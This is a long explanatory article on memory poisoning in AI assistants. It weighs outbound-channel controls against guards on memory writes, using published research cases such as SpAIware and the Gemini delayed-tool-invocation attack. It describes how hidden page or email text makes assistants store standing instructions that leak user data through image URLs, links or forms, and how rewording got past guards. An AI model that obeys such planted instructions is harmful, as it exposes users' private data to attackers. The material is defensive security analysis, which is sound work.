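# Closing data exfiltration channels instead of blocking poisoned memory writes in AI assistants

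## How a poisoned memory turns into a data leak

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot save information about their users and use it in later conversations. This memory spares people from repeating themselves. Someone who mentions being vegetarian once, for example, gets vegetarian recipes from then on. But assistants also read web pages, documents and emails that strangers wrote, and hostile text in them can cause an assistant to save a false fact, or an instruction, that the user never approved. Security researchers call this memory poisoning.

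A false memory entry may only skew the assistant's answers. It causes a data leak when it leads the assistant to send the user's private information to an attacker (exfiltration). After researchers demonstrated such leaks, vendors mostly responded by restricting the images, links and fetched addresses through which data could leave. They did less to prevent false entries from being saved. Whether restricting these channels was the right approach depends on how the parts of the attack work together.

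### What the assistant stores

OpenAI started testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and had extended it to free and paying users by that September, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). The memory was originally a list of short entries. ChatGPT adds an entry when a user asks it to remember something, such as a liking for cookies, or when the model picks up a detail by itself. This step is called the memory write. Security researcher Johann Rehberger examined the mechanism in May 2024 and described it in *ChatGPT*, on his blog Embrace The Red. The model saves an entry by calling a tool named "bio", and the app then shows the notice "Memory updated". The entry remains even if the user deletes the chat it came from, so the user has to delete it separately.

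Since April 2025 ChatGPT has had a second form of memory, a profile that it builds from past chats. Rehberger got the model to print its instructions and published what he saw in Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*. The profile for his main account contained 15 notes on how he liked his answers, 8 summaries of topics he had discussed and 14 facts about him, such as his name, city and profession. It also contained his messages from roughly 40 recent conversations, but not ChatGPT's replies. Rehberger warned that a model can invent some of the instructions it recites, though he checked the results on two accounts. At the time, users had no ordinary way to inspect or edit the profile.

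OpenAI has since put the profile at the centre of the feature. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, much expanded in 2026, that reviews many conversations and rewrites the stored profile of the user. For example, once July is over, it changes a planned trip to Singapore to a past one. Users can now read and correct a summary, though the company's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, cautions that it may leave things out. The page also lists files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources that memory can use, and an inbox is full of text that other people wrote. Users could see when an entry was added to the old list, but a continually revised profile has no single moment for them to watch.

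### Why a stored sentence can work as a command

A language model by itself retains nothing between conversations. Memory has an effect only if the software around the model copies the stored text into the context, the text from which the model generates its reply. Rehberger found both forms of ChatGPT's memory towards the end of the system prompt, which precedes the user's first message and also contains OpenAI's instructions. The saved entries appeared as a numbered, dated list, with the profile sections below.

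The model receives all of this as one sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a poorly written program runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the form's contents as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because they only predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may well do so, even though the candidate never had access to the system.

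In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the assistant reads for the user, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent such attacks. He advises designers to limit what a confused model can do.

Memory makes the confusion last. A note that the user lives in Seattle and an order to do something in every reply are both stored as entries in the same list. Once the original web page has dropped out of the context, the model can't tell that a stranger wrote one of them, unless the system keeps a record of where each entry came from, called provenance. Many systems don't check provenance, so the agent (a model that acts through tools) treats the poisoned entry as what *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) calls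 "trusted prior knowledge".

### How an address carries data out

An outbound channel is any route by which the assistant or its app can send data to an outside party. The channels that matter most here use web addresses, which can carry arbitrary text as well as the name of a site. Web servers commonly log every address requested from them. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker induces a model to compose a web address on the attacker's own server, with the user's email address or the title of a private document added to the end. Once any software requests that web address, the attacker can read the private data in the server's log, even if the server sends no response.

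Images are the classic way to trigger the request. Models format their replies in Markdown, where an image is written as little more than an address. Many chat apps load that address automatically to display the image, which is called Markdown image rendering. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, explained that a successful injection can make the model encode private data in the image's address, and that the user's app then sends out the data when it loads the image.

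An assistant with a browsing tool can also make the request itself. While answering a question, it opens a page whose address contains the data. This happens in the background, so the user may never notice.

With an ordinary link in a reply, the attacker has to wait for someone to click it. Messaging apps remove that wait through link unfurling, in which the app fetches the linked page to show a preview. The security firm PromptArmor tested this with OpenClaw, an agent that people can talk to through messaging apps, and reported in *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* that the default Telegram configuration leaked data as soon as the agent's message arrived. Slack also unfurls links by default, but Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* shows that a developer can turn this off with two settings in the code that posts the message.

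Switching off previews is one outbound control, a rule or check that limits what may leave through a channel. Other controls are meant to keep the channel usable. With a URL allowlist, the app may load listed sites or exact addresses without asking the user. For any other address, it can show the user the address and wait for consent.

### Five stages, and a control for each

Put together, these parts form a chain. Each stage offers its own opportunity to stop the attack.

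| Stage | What happens | Controls that could act here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading | The assistant opens a page, file or email that contains hidden instructions | Filters that look for injected instructions; training that teaches the model to disregard them |
| 2. Writing | The model saves an entry of the attacker's choosing | Write controls, such as a ban on saving while outside content is in the chat, or the user's approval of each entry |
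| 3. Recall | The software copies the entry into a later conversation | Filters that drop or discount entries of doubtful origin; the user's own review of the list |
| 4. Changed behaviour | The model acts on the entry | A check on the entry just before it affects a decision; limits on the tools the model can use |
| 5. Leak | The assistant or its app sends private data to the attacker | Outbound controls, such as an allowlist, a warning before a link opens, or a block on outside images |

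A write control is any rule or check that limits what may enter memory, from what source, or with whose approval. The middle three rows match the usual grouping of memory defences into write-time, read-time and act-time, which *The Price of Safety* (2026) sets out. Reading and leaking are part of prompt injection in general, and both were concerns before assistants had memory.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses two older terms from security engineering: a source is the place where an attacker's influence enters a system, and a sink is the capability through which it does damage. An attacker needs both. In a plain prompt injection, the source and the sink are in the same conversation, but when the assistant has memory, days or weeks can pass between them.

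The notation of *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, makes the delay precise. Let $M_t$ be the state of memory after session $t$, and let $\tau_t$ be the full record of that session, including everything the agent's tools returned. An update operation $U$ produces the new memory from the old memory and the record:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

At the start of the next session a retrieval operation $\rho$ looks at the user's request $x_{t+1}$ and selects the memories to put into the context:

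$$c_{t+1} = \rho(M_t, x_{t+1})$$

Suppose the attacker alters one tool result in session $t_0$, such as the text of a web page. The altered text is part of $\tau_{t_0}$, so $U$ may carry some of it into $M_{t_0}$, and $\rho$ can then bring it into any later session. The attacker never changes the system prompt, the user's requests or any later tool result, so the memory may be the only compromised input in the session where the damage occurs.

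Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, conclude that a monitor that examines one turn at a time cannot observe both ends of the chain. They add that the best phase in which to intervene may not be the one where the attacker got in. This could favour controls where data leaves the system. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, compare such attacks to malware. They describe memory poisoning as the step that gives the attacker a lasting foothold, and they want defences at every step.

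The difficulty of the attack depends a good deal on $U$ and $\rho$. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* lists three things a poisoning attack must do: trigger a write, control what the write contains, and get the entry retrieved later. Many agents retrieve only memories that resemble the user's current request, so the attacker has to guess what the user will ask about. With ChatGPT's saved list, the attacker didn't have to guess, because the software put the list into each new conversation. An entry kept coming back unless the user deleted it or used ChatGPT without memory.

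### SpAIware

Rehberger demonstrated the whole chain on the ChatGPT app for macOS in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, published in September 2024. The demonstration combined two weaknesses that he had already reported separately to OpenAI.

Rehberger had reported the image channel in April 2023. Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same flaw, and Microsoft fixed it the following month with a browser policy that generally stopped outside images from loading, as he recounts in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. OpenAI took until December 2023 to add a check named url_safe, which judges whether an address is safe before the app displays the image.

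The other weakness was that hostile text could make ChatGPT save memories. In May 2024 Rehberger tried three ways of giving it such text. A Google Doc that the user brought into the chat worked, and each bullet point in it became a memory. An uploaded image also worked. When the text was on a web page, ChatGPT at first read it but would not save anything. Rehberger wondered whether OpenAI strictly blocked tool use after browsing, but further tests ruled that out. If the page told the model to generate a picture and save a memory along with it, the save sometimes went through.

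So did a method called delayed tool invocation, in which the injected text makes the assistant act only after the user's next reply, so that the action looks like something the user requested. Neither trick was reliable, but they showed that any resistance came from the model's judgement, which rewording could get around. Rehberger could plant dozens of false memories, or delete all the real ones, in one go. OpenAI closed this first report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability.

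In June 2024 he sent OpenAI a demonstration that combined the two. The user asks ChatGPT to look at a web page or document that contains an injection. The injection makes ChatGPT save a standing instruction to include in future replies an invisible image from a server the attacker controls, with the user's data in the image's address. The May experiments had mostly planted false facts instead. From then on the user chats as usual, and the macOS app sends each message and reply to the attacker's server when it tries to load the image.

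Before ChatGPT had memory, such an image leak exposed only the conversation in which the model read the hostile page. Rehberger's version leaked every later conversation because the attacker's instruction was saved to memory, and ChatGPT loaded it into the system prompt of each new chat even if the user never revisited the page. Rehberger noted that the entry could in principle also make the assistant keep contacting the attacker's server for new instructions. The only obvious sign was the "Memory updated" notice in the first conversation, and users had to click it to see what the entry contained.

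This was possible six months after OpenAI introduced url_safe because each app had to request the check itself. When a reply contained an image address, the ChatGPT web page sent the address to the url_safe service on OpenAI's servers and loaded the image only if the service judged it safe. An app without that step loaded the image unchecked. Rehberger had pointed this out on the day he noticed the check, in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. The iOS app lacked the step, and he advised OpenAI to run the whole check on its servers so that all its apps would benefit. He guessed that the company had left the request to the apps for speed, since replies reach the user's screen piece by piece. The macOS and Android apps came out in 2024 with the same gap.

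In July 2024 Rehberger's hostile page stopped working. He does not say what had changed, but he altered the wording and the attack worked again. In September OpenAI released version 1.2024.247 of the macOS app, which stopped the app from sending messages to an outside server by loading images. The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* also describes the fix as closing the exfiltration route.

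Rehberger said in his write-up that the release had not stopped the planting of memories. A website or an untrusted document, he wrote, "can still invoke the memory tool to store arbitrary memories". He told users to go through their saved memories regularly and delete anything suspicious.

ChatGPT's memory stayed open to malicious writes for some time. In December 2024 the security company Tenable contacted OpenAI about a related flaw, described in *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*. By then ChatGPT handed web browsing to a separate model with no access to the user's memories, presumably to protect them from injections. Tenable's researchers bypassed this by having the browsing model print instructions, which the main model then read and followed. An attacker could start the attack with a comment under a popular article. In May 2025 Rehberger wrote that an attacker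 could still trigger the memory-saving tool without the user's consent.

OpenAI blocked the last stage of the attack, where the data leaves, but a stranger can still add to the assistant's memory. If the block holds, how much does that matter?

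## The case for closing outbound channels

People who favour outbound controls accept that a stranger may get a sentence into an assistant's memory. They argue that nobody knows how to make a model impossible to deceive, so engineers should limit in advance what a deceived model can do. They would first remove its ability to send private data to strangers.

### Injection as social engineering

OpenAI set out this argument in March 2026 in its article on designing agents to resist prompt injection. In an early injection, someone could edit a Wikipedia article to include direct orders to any AI agent that visited, and models often obeyed. As models improved, such orders worked less well, and attackers turned to social engineering.

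OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads like a note from a colleague, mentioning a meeting last Thursday and listing tasks for a restructuring. It adds that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to take an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails for anything about a new employee process.

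A common defence is a filter that classifies incoming text as malicious or ordinary before the agent acts on it. OpenAI reports that such filters don't usually catch attacks this developed. The email is malicious because its claims are false, and a filter that has only the email can't check them. OpenAI therefore considers detecting an injection as hard as detecting a lie. David C adds that blocking known phrases won't work either, because an attacker can reword an instruction in infinitely many ways.

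OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards, and who deals with some customers who lie or make threats to get them. The employer gives its staff rules to follow but expects some customers to fool them anyway. So it uses software to flag likely phishing emails, and its payment system limits how much any customer can get back. That limit works whether or not the worker spots the lie. OpenAI advises developers to consider what controls a human agent would have in a similar situation, and to build those.

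OpenAI decides where to place limits by distinguishing sources, such as text other people wrote, from sinks, such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool. An assistant can't do without sources, because reading them is much of its job, so that leaves the sinks to limit. OpenAI's stated goal is that dangerous actions and transfers of sensitive information should not happen "silently or without appropriate safeguards". It says most attacks it knows of fail because the model's training leads it to refuse. For the rest, it built Safe Url, which is meant to detect when a request would carry information from the conversation to a third party.

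OpenAI has also likened prompt injection to online scams, which nobody has fully solved either. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls that comparison misleading, and the two do differ. An employee can usually tell a manager's instruction from a customer's, which a model can't do reliably. A trick that works on one user's assistant may also work on millions of others. But these differences strengthen the case for limits, because the refund limit matters more when an agent is easier to fool.

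### Three conditions for theft

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", reached a similar conclusion by asking what a thief needs. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) he named three things:

- access to the user's private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

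An assistant that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out is open to theft, and removing any one of the three prevents it. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker can't give the model instructions, and without a way out the stolen data never reaches the attacker. Willison notes that Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, has had a similar rule since 2019. Its code may combine any two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege, but not all three.

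Removing the private data would defeat the purpose of many tools. For an assistant with memory, it would mean switching the memory off, since the memories are private data. Removing untrusted content would rule out web search and email summaries. Untrusted content is also hard to remove completely, because attackers have so many ways to insert it. In one case Willison describes, a company's system automatically turned incoming support emails into tickets, which a programmer's AI tool then read.

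In *OpenAI Help* (2026), Willison wrote that of the three legs of an exfiltration attack, the outbound channel is generally "by far the easiest" to restrict without making a system far less useful. For example, an assistant that can't load an image from an unknown server can still answer most questions.

Vendors were closing outbound channels before ChatGPT had memory. Willison's 2025 article lists 17 products or features in which researchers had found data theft through such channels, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by restricting those channels. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024), which showed how an attacker could steal ChatGPT's memories, also described stopping ChatGPT from opening arbitrary addresses as the most direct fix. It predicted an endless cat-and-mouse game if OpenAI kept that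 feature.

Why not rely on a very good filter instead? *The Economist* suggested in 2025 that AI engineers should learn from Victorian ones, who couldn't trust the quality of their iron and so built in spare strength. Willison rejected this for security, where "99% is a failing grade". Bad iron doesn't look for the weakest part of a bridge, but an attacker does. Suppose a filter stops each attempt with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts gets through is

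$$P = 1 - 0.99^n$$

which is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. Real attackers can do better than this, because they can try out wordings on their own accounts and then use the one that works on everybody else.

Models have become harder to fool since Willison first made this argument. In August 2026 he discussed a test of the coding agent Claude Code that Anthropic had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The agent ran in "auto mode", in which software, instead of the user, approves the agent's actions. None of 720 attempts, drawn from 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, succeeded against the three Claude models tested. Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

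Zero successes in 720 attempts is an impressive result, but it doesn't guarantee that future attacks will fail. Even if the attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, the true success rate could be about 0.4%, which would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding within about 170 attempts. The test also involved a coding agent and measured whether attacks succeeded, not whether a chat assistant would save a false memory.

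### Checking an address and judging a memory

Another reason to prefer outbound controls is a difference in what software can check. Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail even when the system contains an unpredictable model. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences for their "hard guarantees" but says that detecting injections deterministically is still an open research problem. It therefore designs its products so that an injection can succeed without harming the customer's security.

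Software can check an address deterministically by comparing it, character by character, with a list of permitted addresses, so the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker's text was. OpenAI moved from judging whether a site is trustworthy to checking whether the exact address has already appeared on the public web, independently of any user's conversation. An address that the model has just composed from someone's private data is unlikely to pass this check.

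In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of defence directly. They gave a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, a secret such as an access key and asked it to summarise a web page. Hidden text on the page told the model to send the secret to an outside server. With no defence, the model sent it in all 30 runs. A firm instruction never to obey web content reduced this to 67% of runs, while marking the page as untrusted data made no difference by itself. Using both reduced it to 57%.

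An allowlist of four domains then stopped every leak. The model still tried to send the secret in every run, but the software refused each request. The attack was easy because the model was small and the secret was in plain view, though it was also easy to block because the attacker's domain was obviously not on the allowlist. Even so, the experiment shows that an outbound control can prevent a leak when the model doesn't resist the attack at all.

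No similar list could exist for memories, because a useful memory is a new sentence about one particular person, whereas the addresses a user wants to visit are mostly public before the conversation starts. A check on memory writes would have to work out whether the user wanted each memory saved. Refusing everything from outside sources would be too strict, because users sometimes choose to trust outside content. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to follow a recipe, which authorises the steps in that recipe. Similarly, a user might ask an assistant to read an article about allergies and remember its advice.

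A check that allows such requests has to judge what the user meant. If a model makes that judgment, an attacker can try to deceive that model too. The email in OpenAI's example asks the assistant to save the employee's details "for future use", a phrase an honest colleague might also write.

The difference isn't absolute, though, because some private information should leave. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* describes a link to a car search service that reveals that the user lives in London. Visiting it may help the user find a car, but a public list is unlikely to contain every such web address. In such cases ChatGPT may ask the user to approve the link, which makes the decision a matter of judgement again.

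People aren't very good at deciding which requests to allow. In an Anthropic study that Willison reports, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Lan and colleagues also doubt that users can tell whether a request presented as "connectivity verification" is legitimate. An outbound check therefore has the greatest advantage when the software can block unknown addresses without asking the user. The user usually loses an image or a link, whereas a memory that blocked every unknown sentence would be useless.

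Outbound controls also protect data that write controls can't. In January 2026 Willison described an attack on the email assistant Superhuman, in which a hostile email made it send the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker's Google Form through an image address. In an earlier attack on GitLab's assistant Duo, instructions in a public project made it leak private source code. GitLab responded by allowing links and images to point only to trusted domains. Neither attack needed a false memory, so even a perfect write control would not have stopped either one.

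Closing outbound channels can also stop an attacker from stealing genuine memories. In July 2026 Willison reported that the researcher Ayush Paul had got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer through the web addresses it visited. The attack did not require a poisoned memory. Anthropic fixed this by stopping Claude's web tool from following links in pages it had fetched. Microsoft likewise treats a reported leak as one of a class. Besides closing the image channel, it took similar steps against other channels, such as certain untrusted links.

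### Whether write controls can wait

These are good reasons to build outbound controls first, but they don't establish that write controls can wait. Willison's three conditions concern data theft, so removing one prevents only data theft.

A little algebra makes the gap visible. Let $T$ be the harm that poisoned memories would do through data theft if there were no controls, and let $O$ be the harm they would do in every other way. Suppose outbound controls leave a fraction $a$ of the theft, and write controls leave a fraction $b$ of all harm from poisoned entries. With outbound controls alone, the remaining harm is

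$$aT + O$$

Adding write controls would reduce this to $b(aT + O)$, assuming that the two work independently. They would therefore prevent further harm of

$$(1-b)(aT + O)$$

If this amount is small, write controls can wait, but that requires both $a$ and $O$ to be small. For $a$ to be close to zero, the outbound controls must hold, which can't be taken for granted. Even Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes as deterministic, had a flaw that let data out until OpenAI patched it, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). For $O$ to be small, data theft must be the main harm that a poisoned memory does.

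*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) comes close to stating this premise. It holds that any injection that causes real harm must either move private data to an unauthorised destination or trigger a capability the agent didn't have permission to use. But a web page could plant a false memory that makes an assistant recommend one clinic over another. No data leaves, and if the assistant is allowed to save memories and give recommendations, it hasn't exceeded its permissions. Under that definition, the user has suffered no real harm, even if they went to the wrong clinic.

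Some evidence supports the premise. OpenAI says the attacks it sees people develop against ChatGPT most often try to send a secret from a conversation to a third party. Microsoft calls data exfiltration "broadly applicable", whereas the other harmful actions an attacker can cause depend on what each application can do. However, both companies were describing prompt injection in general. The pattern may also partly reflect what is easy to demonstrate, since a researcher can prove a leak with a server log but would find it much harder to prove that a false memory gave someone worse advice.

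OpenAI doesn't claim that outbound controls are enough. Its *Understanding prompt injections* lists link checks as one layer of defense alongside model training, monitoring and other measures. OpenAI's description of Lockdown Mode, which Willison quotes, warns that an injection "could still affect the behavior or accuracy of a response". Rehberger, on Embrace The Red, called OpenAI's newer address checks a significant improvement but noted that they address only the outbound channel, not injection itself.

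The principles behind outbound controls may also support guarding memory writes. Lecture slides from UT Austin that use OpenAI's source-and-sink framing describe sinks as capabilities that can "change or disclose state". Saving a memory changes state, so it could count as a sink, just as sending data out does. David C also recommends a rule, which came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of a given party while it processes that party's text. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's web page couldn't edit the user's memories, because the stranger has no right to edit them.

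## The case for guarding the memory write

Most people who want vendors to guard the memory write also want outbound controls. Rehberger, for example, found the SpAIware weakness again in the coding assistant Windsurf in 2025, and in Embrace The Red's *Windsurf* he advised against loading images from untrusted sites. But the first recommendation on his list was that an assistant should suggest a memory to the user instead of adding it automatically. He noted that the coding agents Devin and Manus already worked this way. He called lasting memory attacks "quite scary and underestimated in the industry".

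Standards groups have moved in the same direction. OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Its list for AI agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), gives memory poisoning its own entry and uses silent data leaks as an example under a different entry, on hijacking an agent's goals. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of the memory entry, who also works for Cisco, a seller of security products, argued that stored context deserves the same scrutiny as credentials.

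Among research papers, *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* argues most directly for guarding the memory write. It holds that defences must work "at the write path, not the input boundary". The "input boundary" here means filters on incoming text, so the paper doesn't reject outbound controls. Four arguments support guarding memory writes as well as outbound channels.

### One write, many sessions

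An ordinary injection works only while the hostile text is in the model's context, but an entry planted in memory only has to get in once. Brodt and colleagues describe an attack that disappears after one interaction as a nuisance, and one that persists as a permanent compromise of the application.

Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, tested how long such an entry lasts. They had a simulated email assistant read one malicious email, then run through up to 100 harmless sessions before the user brought up a sensitive subject, such as tax or health. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and no memory defences, the assistant emailed the user's details to the attacker in 80% to 100% of trials after 100 sessions, depending on the type of memory. The long wait therefore did little to weaken the attack. These figures are for a well-prepared attacker, who had used an automated search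 to refine the emails against a copy of the assistant.

A planted memory does not usually act in every later session. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with software that selects which memories to recall. The software recalled the planted memory at least 90% of the time when the user's new request was on the same subject, and at most 18% of the time when it was unrelated. Even when recalled, the memory seldom affected an ordinary conversation on another subject. A planted preference for one brand of drink, for example, mostly matters when the user is shopping for drinks. An instruction that applies to every reply can affect many more conversations. In *ZombieAgent*, the security company Radware describes a demonstration in which ChatGPT followed a stored instruction to leak data before it answered any question.

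Because a poisoned entry persists, an outbound control has to succeed each time the entry comes back, while a write control has to succeed when the assistant reads the hostile page. This makes little difference to an allowlist, which applies the same rule every time, but a user who sees a warning before a link opens has to refuse it every time. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) found that recording an entry's origin when it was written, and limiting what the entry could do based on that origin, stopped all the attacks in its test, whether they waited for no sessions or eight.

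### Harm that needs no outbound channel

Rehberger wrote that the memory attack on Windsurf compromises the confidentiality, integrity and availability of all future conversations. Confidentiality fails when data leaks. Integrity fails when the assistant gives false answers or, in a coding tool, inserts a backdoor into the user's program. Availability fails when a stored instruction makes the assistant refuse to help. Outbound controls protect confidentiality, but keeping a poisoned entry out of memory prevents it from causing any of the three failures.

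The algebra from the case for outbound controls shows how good a write control would need to be. As before, $T$ is the harm from data theft, $O$ is the other harm from poisoned memories, and $b$ is the fraction of both that a write control lets through. A perfect outbound control would leave $O$. A write control alone would leave $b(T+O)$, which is smaller if

$$b < \frac{O}{T+O}$$

If theft makes up four fifths of the harm, a write control beats a perfect outbound control when it lets through less than a fifth. If theft makes up 99%, the write control must let through less than 1% to do better. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the size of $O$, and Microsoft's reports of planted product recommendations are relevant to that. The comparison also leaves out thefts that need no planted memory, such as the one from Superhuman.

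### Instructions that outlive the repair

Closing a channel doesn't delete the entries that were meant to use it. An entry may do nothing for months and then become dangerous when the vendor adds a feature. The timeline below is hypothetical.

| Month | Hypothetical event |
|---|---|
| January | An assistant reads a hostile page and saves an instruction to pass on whatever the user says about their health, by any route available. The app blocks outside images and unknown links, so nothing leaves. |
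| February | A researcher reports the page. The vendor confirms that no data can get out and closes the report. The entry stays in the user's memory. |
| August | The vendor adds a connector that lets the assistant fill in online forms. |
| September | The user asks about a diagnosis. The software recalls the entry, the attack resumes, and the assistant sends the details to a form that the attacker owns. |

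The vendor's conclusion in February was correct at the time. By September, the hostile page could have been offline for months.

For this to work, the attacker must have worded the entry loosely enough to fit a connector that didn't exist yet. An instruction that mentions only images would probably stay harmless. But an entry could also tell the assistant to check a public page for new instructions, a possibility Rehberger raised with SpAIware. The page's address would contain nothing about the user, so a check for private data in addresses might allow it. The attacker could then update the instructions once the new connector was added.

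Google limited earlier data theft from Gemini by restricting how it displayed links. According to Techzine, Google then took no further steps against the underlying injection or delayed tool invocation, because there was no longer a known way to get data out. Google later gave Gemini a memory, and Rehberger planted false entries in it using delayed tool invocation, which he had reported more than a year earlier.

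Channels that seem closed can also turn out to be open. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes how Gemini's browsing feature could send a user's saved information to an attacker even after Google restricted images and links. In Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, Rehberger reports getting past ChatGPT's check on addresses and extracting memories and past chats.

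These cases show that old techniques can work against new features and that earlier fixes can be bypassed in new ways. None of them shows a stored entry leaking data through a channel that opened later. Das and colleagues showed an entry surviving 100 sessions, but their assistant could send email throughout. The hypothetical combines a persistent entry with a newly opened channel, which researchers have demonstrated separately.

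Several measures would defeat it, including expiry. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends removing stored memory when it is no longer needed. *ASI06*, an undated working draft of OWASP's memory entry by Joshua Beck, Idan Habler and a third contributor, suggests treating memory like a cache and clearing it at regular intervals. If entries lasted 90 days, the entry from January would be gone by August. Expiry would also delete useful entries, such as the note that the user is vegetarian, unless the system renewed them.

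The vendor could also re-check stored entries before launching the connector. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* proposes monitoring entries after the write and comparing them with what the agent has permission to do, including which outside addresses it may contact. This would probably catch an instruction to pass on health information, but a false fact would be harder to catch, especially if nobody had recorded where it came from. The entry might also have remained harmless if the vendor had applied its existing outbound checks to the connector from the first day, but vendors don't always do this, as OpenAI's new apps in 2024 show.

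### Bad advice long after the bad page

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* retells an example from the security firm Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Hidden text near the bottom presents a company as the official provider of emergency bookings, and the assistant saves this as a fact. A month later an airline cancels the user's flight, and the assistant recommends that company. The user can't have seen the hidden text and has little reason to suspect a page from a month ago. David Kasabji of the IT services company Conscia similarly says in O'Flaherty (2026), *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, that the assistant may act on the false entry during a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker.

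Users can easily miss a memory write. Windsurf showed a small sign in the corner of the screen when it saved a memory, and the user needed a couple of clicks to find the entry. Even Rehberger, who was studying the feature, sometimes didn't notice a new memory right away during normal use. Das and colleagues add that some systems store memories in a form users can't inspect.

The assistant may not behave oddly later, either. Pulipaka and colleagues found that planted memories worked best when they looked like useful background, such as a preference or a requirement of the user's work. The model could follow the memory and still appear to do what the user had asked.

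One reason to check a memory entry at the write, rather than just at some point before the harm, is that the system has more to judge it by. When the assistant is about to save an entry, the system still has the page the assistant read, the user's request and the proposed entry, and can compare them. A month later it may have only the entry, which looks like any other fact about the user.

### Who decides what to save?

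Supporters of outbound controls can reply that a model would have to make this comparison, and that an attacker can fool it too.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* tested four prompt injection defences against memory attacks. The best one detected 84% of attacks with recognisable patterns in the text, but only 43% of those that looked like legitimate content, such as a network guide that describes re-entering a password at the attacker's site as standard procedure. These defences examined incoming text. *MemPoison* (2026) found that checks on the memory entries themselves also become much less effective when an attack is subtler than direct corruption. Pulipaka and colleagues instructed the model Kimi K2.6 not to save memories from outside content, which reduced successful writes to 6%, but an attack adapted to those instructions succeeded 65% of the time.

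Gemini's own guard, which generally kept it from using its memory tool while handling an untrusted document, failed in a simpler way. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Rehberger had a document about Albert Einstein make Gemini end its summary by offering to tell the user more. Gemini then treated the user's yes as a request to save false memories. Rehberger recommended that Gemini ask for explicit confirmation before saving, which would at least separate agreeing to hear about Einstein from agreeing to a new memory.

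A write control can record where an entry came from instead of judging its content. *SMSR* (2026) proves, within its formal model, that a defence without provenance can't guarantee protection against an attacker who adapts to it. Its own system adds a cryptographic signature to each entry when it is written, and this blocked every unsigned entry in its tests. But an agent that has been fooled can still save a poisoned entry by the normal route. In a test of this attack, SMSR's full set of defences cut the success rate from 65% to 5%. A record of origin is useful evidence, but it can't show whether the user wanted the entry.

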